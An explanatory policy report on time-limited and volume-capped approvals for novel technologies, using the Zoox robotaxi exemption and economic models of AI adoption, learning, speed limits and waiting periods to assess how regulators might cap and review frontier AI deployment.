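# Sunset clauses and volume caps as conditions on approving novel AI systems

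## What time limits and volume caps on an approval do

A limited approval allows a product to be deployed only until a set date, only up to a set quantity, or both. Regulators use it when they know too little about a new product to approve it outright but do not want to keep it off the market until they know more. Drug and vehicle regulators have issued limited approvals for decades. Regulators now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because tests before release poorly predict how a system will behave once many people use it.

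The approval for the robotaxi built by the US company Zoox has both a time limit and a volume cap. The vehicle has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, so it cannot meet federal safety standards that assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets those standards, exempted it from parts of eight of them. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, lists the cap as 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had 105 vehicles in its demonstration fleet at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

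The end date is a sunset clause, which means the approval ends that day unless someone decides to renew it. The 2,500 is a volume cap, which limits how much of a product a company may deploy. A regulator can count it in vehicles, users, tasks or some other unit. The cap is meant to limit exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven for a robotaxi or perhaps hours of work for a software agent. Renewal evidence is the data the regulator later uses to decide whether to extend, widen, narrow or end the approval.

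The default at expiry is what happens if nobody has made a decision by the approval's end date. The approval may lapse, continue, or continue only while a renewal application is pending. Zoox's exemption follows the third rule. The governing regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* (July 2026 text), lets a company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption ends keep the exemption until the agency grants or denies the application. The regulation sets no deadline for that decision, so July 31, 2028 is a firm end date only if Zoox fails to apply in time.

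### Expiring laws, expiring approvals and review dates

Laws can also have sunset clauses. The government usually loses a power when a regulatory law expires, whereas a company loses a permission when its approval does.

The US Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defense, expires unless Congress renews it. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, Congress has re-enacted it many times, including in 2019 for a term ending in September 2025, and has let four of its seven original titles lapse. A 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. Had the Act lapsed while the order stood, the reporting duty would have lost its legal basis, but every model would have stayed on the market. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes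 an international limit on computing power for AI that would also expire, after five years. Developers could then continue with fewer restrictions.

A review date is weaker than a sunset clause or a volume cap because it only commits somebody to look at a question, and nothing changes if they don't. A sunset clause takes effect even if nobody acts. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, published a framework for regulating advanced AI in which a government agency reviews, at least once a year, the criteria for which developers the rules cover. If the agency skipped a year, the old criteria would stay in force.

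### What each limit does

A volume cap bounds the harm a product can do before anyone knows more about it. In rough terms:

expected harm = units deployed × use per unit × chance of harm per unit of use × severity of each harm

The regulator does not know the last two quantities, but it can fix the first. If Zoox deployed its full allowance at the start of each year, it would run 2,500 vehicles in the first year and 5,000 in the second, or 7,500 vehicle-years in all. Its 105 demonstration vehicles would add up to 210 vehicle-years over the same two years, under 3 percent of that total. The cap therefore restrains very little at present, though it would matter if the company grew quickly. It also does not limit how many miles each vehicle drives.

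A volume cap limits total harm most reliably when harm grows in proportion to the number of units. That assumption can fail for vehicles that run the same software, because a fault could appear in all of them at once. It is even weaker for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, worry that such models could let a non-expert design and synthesize biological weapons, and that they could spread so fast that people get around the safeguards. Capping such a model at a thousand users makes it less likely that someone who would misuse it gets access, but doesn't limit what that person could do with it.

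An end date forces a new decision and can shift the burden of proof to the applicant. Under the general rules, a company can lose a vehicle exemption either early or when its term ends. To end it early, NHTSA must determine that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the statute, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. At the end of the term, the company has to reapply, and under the U.S. Code a renewal must meet the same requirements as the original grant. A company in Zoox's position would again have to show, with a detailed analysis, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies with the standards. Thin evidence therefore makes it harder for NHTSA to end an exemption early, but also harder for the company to renew it.

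How much a time limit matters depends on the approval's other terms. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, Zoox's conditions let NHTSA modify, suspend or revoke its authorization at the agency's discretion. NHTSA can therefore already withdraw the authorization more easily than under the general rules. But the default at expiry favors companies, because a company that has filed for renewal on time loses nothing if the decision is delayed. The two-year maximum also applies to each grant, and the statute doesn't limit the number of renewals.

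An end date may also help a regulator in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges that US rules on AI might face, advises regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An approval with a stated term settles part of this in advance, since the regulator promised the holder nothing beyond the end date.

Neither a time limit nor a volume cap produces evidence by itself. For example, railroad associations asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking, for a five-year renewal of an exemption from driving-hours limits that they use when crews must respond to unplanned events. FMCSA's notice, *Hours of Service of Drivers*, announced a provisional six-month renewal. The approaching expiry date prompted the agency to act, but it still had to ask the associations for more information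 before making a final decision.

Evidence comes from separate conditions that regulators have to write into the approval. According to Baker Donelson, Zoox must send monthly reports on events such as disengagements of the driving system, lane departures and traffic citations, and must supply crash data and video after incidents. NHTSA wants the data partly to help it develop a national standard for automated vehicles. The general regulation would have required much less. When a company applies to renew an exemption of this kind, the only fact about the first period that it must add is the number of vehicles sold. Drug regulators often go further and require a company to run a confirmatory study after approval to test whether the expected benefit or safety is real.

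There is some tension between the cap and the evidence. A small fleet drives fewer miles, so rare failures take longer to show up.

### Telling learning from lock-in

The argument for limited approvals is that they allow learning, meaning that evidence gathered under the approval can change the next decision. The worry is lock-in, where regulators renew or expand the approval regardless of the evidence because users, investment or politics have come to depend on the system. It is easy to argue for either explanation afterwards, so it is worth deciding beforehand what would count as a sign of each.

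The refusal rate is the easiest thing to count and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose two agencies each renew 90 approvals out of 100, and at each agency ten of the 100 products performed badly. One agency refused exactly those ten. The other refused one of the bad products and nine good ones, for reasons unrelated to performance. Their refusal rates are identical, but only one of them learned anything. What separates them is the gap between two shares:

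learning gap = share of products with good evidence that were renewed − share of products with bad or missing evidence that were renewed

The gap is 100 percentage points for the first agency and zero for the second, which renewed 90 percent of each group. Lock-in shows up as high renewal rates in both groups with a gap near zero. Missing evidence should count as bad evidence, because otherwise a company could protect its approval by collecting none. Withdrawals by companies that expect a refusal should count as refusals, or the agency will look more lenient than it is.

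Often there is only one case and no comparison group, so learning has to be judged by whether the evidence changed the outcome, or would have if it had come out differently. Renewing an approval on good data can count as learning, but this is more convincing if the regulator wrote down in advance which results would lead it to refuse or narrow the approval, and then based its decision on those results. NHTSA plans to issue Zoox operational authorizations that "may update and expand" as the technology matures. If NHTSA ever narrows one in response to the monthly reports, that will be better evidence of learning than several expansions.

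The time from the first approval to a final decision, including any provisional extensions, also matters. An agency that keeps granting provisional extensions never refuses anyone, so its refusal rate alone would not show that it is putting off final decisions. By this measure, the railroad exemption would still count as unresolved after its six-month renewal.

Some approvals will end in a way that fits neither label neatly. NHTSA is revising its vehicle safety standards and expects that exemptions for individual vehicles may become unnecessary once it finishes, so it may never have to decide whether to renew Zoox's exemption. Whether that counts as learning would depend on whether data from Zoox's vehicles changed how the agency rewrote the standards.

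### Frontier models in law, and the proposals to license them

At the end of 2026, no US statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, so there is no general approval to which a time limit or volume cap could be attached. A June 2026 executive order only asks developers to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models, citing national security concerns*). The government can still intervene against particular models, and that month it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). LawAI concludes that a standing licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Mark and Scher agree, citing the major questions doctrine, under which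 courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on decisions of great importance.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). The developer then has extra duties but does not have to wait for a license. This compute threshold determines which models get more scrutiny, unlike a volume cap, which would limit how widely a model could be used afterwards.

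Anderljung and colleagues (2023) listed licenses for deployment, and potentially for development, as one way to enforce safety standards. Their summary of the scheme sets no expiry date or volume cap for the license. It calls for developers to repeat risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities comes to light, rather than on a set date. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes licenses for hardware, training and deployment, with continued testing of deployed models, but also without time or volume limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators might in time approve large training runs in advance and then decide separately whether to authorize release.

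Another line of work borrows from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). "An FDA for AI", by Carpenter and Ezell, examined the idea, and *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) drew on their work to argue that "approval regulation" should be seriously considered, with several preparatory steps to come first. Mark and Scher describe approval regulation as requiring companies to demonstrate safety through extensive testing before they may market a product. Their version for AI has approval gates at training, at release of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and at access through an online interface. It sets no time limit or volume cap on any of these approvals. It therefore omits a part of the drug model that seems relevant here, since clinical trials give a new drug to a small number of people before a larger one.

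The campaign group ControlAI sets out a more detailed scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It has a training license for models above 10^25 FLOP, a compute license for data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second, and an application license for developers who build on a licensed model. Applications that add no significant capability would get automatic approval. The regulator could revoke the licenses of developers who break its prohibitions, and a safety board could order a shutdown. The scheme specifies no expiry date or limit on deployment, so a permission would end only if the regulator acted.

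Anthropic's 2026 framework leaves even more of the initiative to the government. It applies to developers that have models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish risk reports every six months and engage independent evaluators. An agency could then seek remedies if, for example, an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on the use of models already deployed. Restricting use could work much like a volume cap, but it would come after the danger had appeared. The framework's one true time limit applies to the regulator. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court, and emergency measures against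 an imminent catastrophic risk would be reversed after a set period unless the court upheld them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an expiring permission for computer chips. Devices would need a cryptographic license, in effect a digital key issued by an authority, before they could carry out very large training runs. The license could be time-limited, so that the authority could revoke it in practice by not issuing the next one. In a stricter version, the device would need an unexpired license for any use, so the authority could turn it off remotely. To soften this, the paper suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, so that a lapsed license would limit what the hardware could do without shutting it down.

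## Deciding when a limited approval beats full approval, refusal or delay

A regulator that is unsure about a product can sometimes do better by learning more before making the main decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". A limited approval has option value if a small release could reveal something that would change the decision about a large one, and the regulator could still refuse the large one afterwards. The value is greatest when the large release would be irreversible.

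### A worked example

Suppose a regulator believes that a new AI system is benign with probability 0.9. Full release would bring gains worth 100 if the system is benign and losses worth 1,500 if it is harmful. Its expected value is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60

Refusal is worth zero, so a regulator with only these two options should refuse, even though the system is probably fine.

Now add a trial at 5 percent of full scale. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, the trial is worth 5 percent of −60, or −3. Suppose it exposes a harmful system 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm about a benign one, and the regulator moves to full release only after a clean trial. A benign system always passes, which contributes 90. A harmful one slips through with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which costs 30. The whole plan is worth

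−3 + 90 − 30 = 57

The trial has a small expected loss, but it is worth running because of what the regulator learns from it. After a clean trial, the probability that the system is benign rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.92, or about 98 percent, which is above the 93.75 percent needed to make full release worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the trial detects harm with probability d, the plan is worth −3 + 90 − 150 × (1 − d), which is positive only when d is above 42 percent. Below that, refusal is better. False alarms matter less with these numbers. If the trial wrongly flagged a benign system 10 percent of the time, the plan's value would fall by 9.

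The regulator could also wait. Suppose laboratory research over the same period would expose a harmful system half the time. Waiting is then worth 90 − 75 = 15, which beats refusal but not the trial. Waiting would beat the trial too if research would expose a harmful system more than 78 percent of the time.

| Decision | Chance of catching a harmful system first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval now | none | −60 |
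| Refusal | not needed | 0 |
| Delay, then release if research finds nothing | 50% | 15 |
| Trial, then release if the trial is clean | 80% | 57 |
| Trial, then release whatever the trial finds | 80%, but ignored | −63 |

The last row, lock-in, is the worst choice in the table. Even a regulator that ignores only half of all alarms in effect cuts its detection rate from 80 percent to 40, which is too low for the trial to be worth running. So a regulator that expects to give in to pressure at renewal about half the time would do better to refuse at the start.

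### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The example took the detection rates as given. Economists who model new technologies disagree about how fast to release them largely because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology such as generative AI that many sectors can adopt. It raises productivity but may also do damage through misuse. They assume that society learns about the risks over time, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that this learning does not depend on how much anybody uses the technology. Early adoption therefore increases exposure to harm without adding knowledge, so the best path in the model is to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

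The 2024 version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster technical progress calls for slower adoption if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A more productive system does more damage if it turns out badly, so there is more to lose by adopting it too early.

Firms that do not bear all of the damage from AI adopt it at the wrong pace. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred remedy as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. A regulator following this advice might set a separate volume cap for each use of a system, with tighter caps where mistakes do more damage.

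In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Delaying adoption then delays the discovery of problems, so Gans finds that such learning generally favors faster adoption. The case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible.

Both results can be right, but for different harms. Specialists can probably test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and they learn little more from a public release. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much harder to detect without users. For each serious harm, a regulator should therefore ask whether a small release would reveal it sooner than testing would. If Gans is right about reversibility, a sunset clause that regulators enforce could also justify a larger first release, because it makes adoption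 easier to undo.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, combine testing with liability, which makes developers pay for harm that their systems cause. Liability gives a developer a reason to stop when its own information suggests that the system is harmful. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may disregard any harm beyond that amount. Koh and Sanguanmoo examine this limit in an extension of their model and find that payments after the fact reduce the conflict between developer and regulator but do not remove it.

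### A hard cap when the developer knows more

In the worked example, the regulator could see the trial's results. In practice, developers often learn about problems first and have little reason to report them. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that protects the regulator no matter what the developer learns or how quickly.

They worry most about what they call weak optimism. In the example, suppose the developer would bear only 300 of the 1,500 loss. It would then want full release whenever the system is more than 75 percent likely to be benign, while the regulator would want 93.75 percent. Now suppose a month passes without any sign of harm, and a harmful system would have had a one in five chance of revealing itself in that time. The probability that the system is benign rises from 90 percent to just under 92. The developer, now more confident, wants to expand, but a regulator with the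 same information would still not allow it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst case for a regulator without a hard limit is when bad news arrives rarely and, until it does, the developer stays just optimistic enough to continue. The regulator's expected loss can then grow without bound. They think this kind of learning is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic or a market crash. A tax proportional to scale does not reliably prevent unbounded losses, but one that rises steeply enough can.

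Their theorem concerns a developer that chooses a level of development or deployment, l, which it can raise but never lower. Developer and regulator start with the same probability p that the technology is beneficial. U(p, l) is the developer's expected payoff from stopping at level l, and V(p, l) is the regulator's. For any belief each side has a single best level, which rises with optimism, and the developer's is at least as high as the regulator's. Now define

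L* = the smallest level l that maximizes [U(p, l) − U(p, 0)] + V(p, l)

fee = U(p, L*) − U(p, 0)

**Theorem (2024).** Charging the fixed fee described above and forbidding any level beyond L* gives the regulator the highest guaranteed payoff of any schedule of taxes, subsidies and limits that depends only on the level the developer reaches. The guaranteed payoff is the regulator's payoff in the worst case over all the ways the developer might learn.

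The proof begins with a developer that learns nothing. Such a developer will not take part if it has to pay more than its whole expected gain, so the regulator cannot get more than the maximum of the first expression, and no rule can guarantee more than that. The cap and fee always deliver at least this amount. To see why, suppose first that the developer always goes up to L*. Its beliefs may rise or fall along the way, but they do not change on average, so the regulator's average payoff is the same as if nobody had learned anything. Now let the developer stop early when it gets bad news. The regulator is more cautious, so it also prefers stopping early to going on to L*. Learning can therefore only help the regulator under this rule.

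It matters for this argument that developers pay nothing extra below the cap. A single fee at the start leaves a developer free to respond to what it learns, but a tax on each further step could make it stop just to avoid the tax.

The drawback of this protection is that the cap also stops a developer that has excellent evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in the worst case, no schedule of payments can separate well-founded confidence from weak optimism. If the regulator learns too, the best rule is a cap that changes only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. A developer's eagerness to expand should not affect the cap until the regulator can check the reasons for it. They liken this rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test a product under supervision, for a limited time and under altered rules. However, a theorem about an ideal sandbox is not evidence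 about how real ones perform.

### A cap on the speed of scaling

In the 2024 paper's main model, the developer learns only by scaling up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by use and learning by waiting. Some side effects, for example, become visible only after enough people have used a product for long enough. The regulator therefore has to consider both how far deployment has gone and how much time has passed.

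Suppose first that the regulator controlled deployment itself. It would choose levels l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_T for periods 1 to T, each based on what it knew by then, to maximize

E[ V(μ₁, l₁) + β V(μ₂, l₂) + … + β^(T−1) V(μ_T, l_T) ]

Here μ is the current belief that the technology is beneficial, V is the regulator's expected payoff in that period, and β is a discount factor below 1. An adaptive speed limit uses the solution to this problem as a ceiling. In each period the developer may go up to the level the regulator would have chosen, free of charge.

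By Theorem 1 (2026), the adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the highest payoff it can guarantee however the developer learns, provided the developer knows at least as much as the regulator. The guarantee also holds for any developer that weighs gains against losses at least as favorably as society does.

**Theorem 2 (2026).** If there are finitely many possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

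The argument for the first theorem again starts from a developer with no private information. Against this developer, the regulator can do no better than follow its own ideal plan, so that plan sets an upper limit on any guarantee. Under the speed limit, a developer can depart from the plan only by going more slowly, which it might do to keep the option of staying small if bad news arrives later. Because the developer is more eager for the technology than society is, any caution that benefits the developer also benefits society.

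For the second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any rule with the same guarantee must set the same ceiling and let the developer reach it without a net penalty. Suppose such a rule also rewarded the developer for reaching the ceiling. The regulator could later benefit from flattening the reward, because the developer would then stop early more often. The regulator would therefore want to change the rule, so the rule would not be time-consistent.

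Time-consistency matters for lock-in because developers can ignore a threat that the regulator will later have reason to drop. But the regulator in the theorem cares only about public welfare. The model leaves out customers who protest when a service closes and ministers who want the investment to stay.

The theorem also supports volume caps more than sunset clauses. The model never lets deployment fall, so it can't represent an approval that expires and takes the product off the market. The theorem supports a cap that starts low and rises as evidence comes in. An argument for an end date needs other grounds, such as Gans's point about reversibility or the way expiry shifts the burden of proof to the company.

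### Limiting danger and delay together

Developers and governments usually want a promise that safety rules will not delay a technology for too long. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can make that promise and still limit the danger. The risk ceiling caps the monthly chance of a catastrophe, which Li Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Under the deadline, no step in capability may arrive more than a set number of months late, since a rival could otherwise take the lead. The regulator has to commit to both limits without knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides.

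A ceiling implies a minimum development time:

minimum time = ln(unprotected monthly hazard of the final model ÷ ceiling) ÷ fastest possible rate of safety learning

In Li Gan's scenario, development runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the research takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the deadline. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, it takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the deadline and the danger ceiling.

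Li Gan also describes a policy that can keep both. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development path. Because computing power has grown by then, development needs a smaller share of it, which leaves the rest for safety research. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, against 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two.

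These figures are illustrations based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Li Gan notes that AI researchers put the risk at 5 to 10 percent in surveys. A lower overall risk doesn't change the two productivity thresholds, because the ceiling in the scenario falls with it.

Li Gan separates two dangers. Operating a model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and moving to a stronger model adds a danger that depends on the size of the jump, not on how fast the developer makes it. Slowing down therefore prolongs the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless somebody uses the time to make the system safer. Early in the scenario, each month of a pause helps, but from about month 16 a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good because the model already in use is so dangerous. Similarly, if a regulator repeatedly extends a capped system's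 approval while nobody is collecting evidence or fixing problems, the extensions only add exposure.

### The proposed waiting period for frontier models

AI developers are beginning to use waiting as a safety measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes speed limits among five principles for regulating frontier AI. He is concerned that AI models will help to build their successors faster than people can follow, so he proposes that developers wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, a period it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

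This is learning by waiting in a narrow sense. The developer can study the new model during the wait, but does not yet use it to speed up research. Unlike a sunset clause, which ends permission by default, this arrangement grants permission when the waiting period runs out, whether or not anybody has learned anything. It could respond to evidence because the agency can lengthen the wait.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement in a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126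 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new model has to go through one, but it is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates the total delay if the 14-day wait applies to each generation of models. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of control, and that no progress happens during each wait. The six waits then add up to 84 days. He thinks even this is hopelessly short and that Anthropic should stop.

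Li Gan's scenario assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. As a rough estimate, a complete halt of 14 days would then remove about 4 percent, and one of 60 to 90 days about 16 to 22 percent. The proposed waits would reduce danger less than a complete halt, because other research continues.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. Anthropic has separately delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that it used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That work is useful, though the number of fixes doesn't measure how far the risk fell. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Unlike a fixed 14-day period, this ties the delay to evidence, although the company is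 judging its own progress.

### Where the case for a small first step weakens

In the worked example, a trial at 5 percent of full scale was assumed to carry 5 percent of the possible harm. That proportion doesn't hold for a model that could help a single user make a biological weapon. The trial in the example stops being worthwhile once it carries more than about 43 percent of the possible harm. If it carries all of the harm, the regulator takes nearly the whole risk of a full release to learn whether to allow one. For harms like this, a regulator has to rely on tests before release or on refusal.

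Competition also weakens a cap. If one company is allowed to serve only 5 percent of its potential customers, the rest may go to a rival whose equally risky system has no cap. Total exposure then hardly changes, although the trial can still produce useful evidence about similar systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer, and Li Gan represents rivals only through the deadline, so their results do not settle how strict a cap should be when developers are racing each other.

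People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether to delay when competitors might not. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. A regulator whose rules cover every important supplier in its market avoids part of this problem. Such coverage is easier to achieve for robotaxis on public roads than for software that anyone can reach online.

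A regulator also has to be able to observe what it is limiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that it can observe the level of deployment and stop any excess. For waiting periods, annawang (2026) suggests a partial check in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and the waiting period would start that day. The auditor could then verify when the wait began and which model it covers, but would still need a way to find out whether staff were using the model early.

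Hiding incidents may be a bigger problem than hiding the scale of use. If the developer in the worked example secretly ran the trial at 20 percent of full scale, the expected cost would rise from 3 to 12 and the plan would still be worth 48. If it concealed half of the incidents that would have exposed a harmful system, the detection rate would fall to 40 percent and the plan would be worth less than refusal. This comparison holds only while harm is proportional to use, but it suggests that a regulator with few inspectors should often have them check incident reports before counting users.

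Finally, a trial delays the benefits of a good system. This hardly matters in the worked example, because the regulator would not have approved full release anyway, but it matters more when the system is probably safe. If the probability that the system is benign is 0.99, immediate full release is worth 84. A trial that catches harm 80 percent of the time is worth about 4 itself and leads to a later release worth 96. If the delay destroys more than about 17 percent of that later value, the regulator should approve the system immediately. Limited approval may also reduce investment. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability, and companies that cannot tell whether a regulator will renew an approval may respond similarly.

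Fast adoption does harm of its own, even if nobody learns anything from going slowly. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) compares two paths to the same final level of automation. AI goes from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. Because retraining schemes have limited capacity, 26 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good on the fast path, compared with 8 percent on the slow path. The fast path is worthwhile only if AI raises labor productivity by at least 7.2 percent by the time adoption is complete. A cap on a single system would do little to prevent this harm, since it comes from the pace of adoption across the whole economy.

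### When a limited approval fits

A limited approval is likely to be the best choice when all of these hold:

- The regulator is too unsure to justify full release, or the cost of waiting is small compared with the harm it might avoid. Otherwise it should approve the system.
- Real use would reveal serious problems that testing and time would not. Otherwise delay gives the same information with less exposure.
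- A small release carries only a small part of the possible harm, and the company can withdraw or contain it.
- The regulator can verify both the scale of use and the incidents that would count against the system.
- Users turned away by the cap would not simply move to an equally risky system without one.
- The regulator is willing and able to refuse expansion after a bad result.

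## Choosing what to count and whom the cap covers

A regulator that caps an approval must choose what the cap counts, and the wrong unit can leave a company unrestrained. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* section, under which NHTSA exempted Zoox, allows an exemption for "not more than 2,500 vehicles to be sold" in any 12-month period. Zoox is not allowed to sell its robotaxis to the public (Carrier Management, 2026), so a count of sales would stay at zero however many it ran. NHTSA solved this by interpreting the limit to include vehicles that a company makes and then operates commercially, for example to carry paying passengers (*Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*).

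AI services make the choice harder because developers mostly sell access, and customers use very different amounts of it. One person may ask a chatbot one question a week, while a business may run hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Units for an AI system

| Unit | Harm it limits best | How to measure it | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Accidents, if people use the system about equally | Verified accounts active each month | Extra accounts, shared logins, heavier use per person |
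| Approved customers | Misuse by strangers | Contracts and identity checks | Resale, stolen credentials |
| Sessions or tokens | Errors that occur at a steady rate per answer | Server logs and bills | Longer sessions, or more work per token |
| Agent-hours | Accidents by agents working unsupervised | Start and stop times in logs | Faster agents |
| Simultaneous copies | Faults that strike every copy at once | Peak number of active sessions | More work for each copy |
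| Computing power | Accidents across all of a developer's products | Chips, electricity, cloud bills | More efficient models, data centers abroad |
| Tasks or sectors | Severe harm from a single mistake | Contract terms, tool permissions, samples of use | Disguised requests |

A cap on users doesn't measure how much each user does. A thousand people who each use an assistant for an hour a day account for 1,000 hours of daily use, while a single business running 500 agents around the clock accounts for 12,000. Counting agent-hours, the hours that each agent works, captures this difference. But agents get faster, so an agent may take several times as many actions in an hour next year as it does today. If the worry is about particular actions, such as payments or database changes, the regulator could count those instead.

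Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. They are easy to count because developers already bill for them, but their number is a poor measure of risk. Summarizing a long report uses many tokens and rarely hurts anyone, while a short command can delete a company's files.

A cap on simultaneous copies limits the number that are running when a shared fault appears and that staff would have to stop. It doesn't limit total use over a year. One set of model weights on a server can handle many conversations at once, so the regulator should count active sessions rather than copies of the weights.

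Another option is to limit how many systems each human supervises. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a District of Columbia bill that would let the city set a ratio of remote operators to automated vehicles. Under a similar ratio for AI agents, a company could expand deployment only as fast as it hired people to supervise the agents, though the rule would achieve little if those people approved everything without reviewing it.

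Regulators can check computing power without relying on a developer's own logs. But a cap fixed in computing operations loosens as algorithms become more efficient. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent a year. At that rate, the same cap would allow roughly five times as much use after one year and 25 times as much after two.

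Limits on tasks or sectors control how severe the harm can be instead of how much the system is used. They are hard to enforce on a general-purpose model because a user can disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. They work better as limits on the tools a system can access. An agent with no connection to a bank's payment system can't make payments, whatever the user types.

### Why a user cap does little against a single misuser

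Suppose that 10 million people want to use a model, and that one in 100,000 of them would use it to cause a catastrophe and is capable of doing so. Accidents grow roughly in proportion to use, so admitting one million people instead of 10 million prevents about 90 percent of them. For a catastrophe, what matters is whether even one capable misuser gets in:

chance of admitting at least one misuser = 1 − (1 − q)^N

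Here N is the number of users and q is the share who are capable misusers.

| Users admitted | Accidents, relative to 10 million users | Chance of at least one misuser |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

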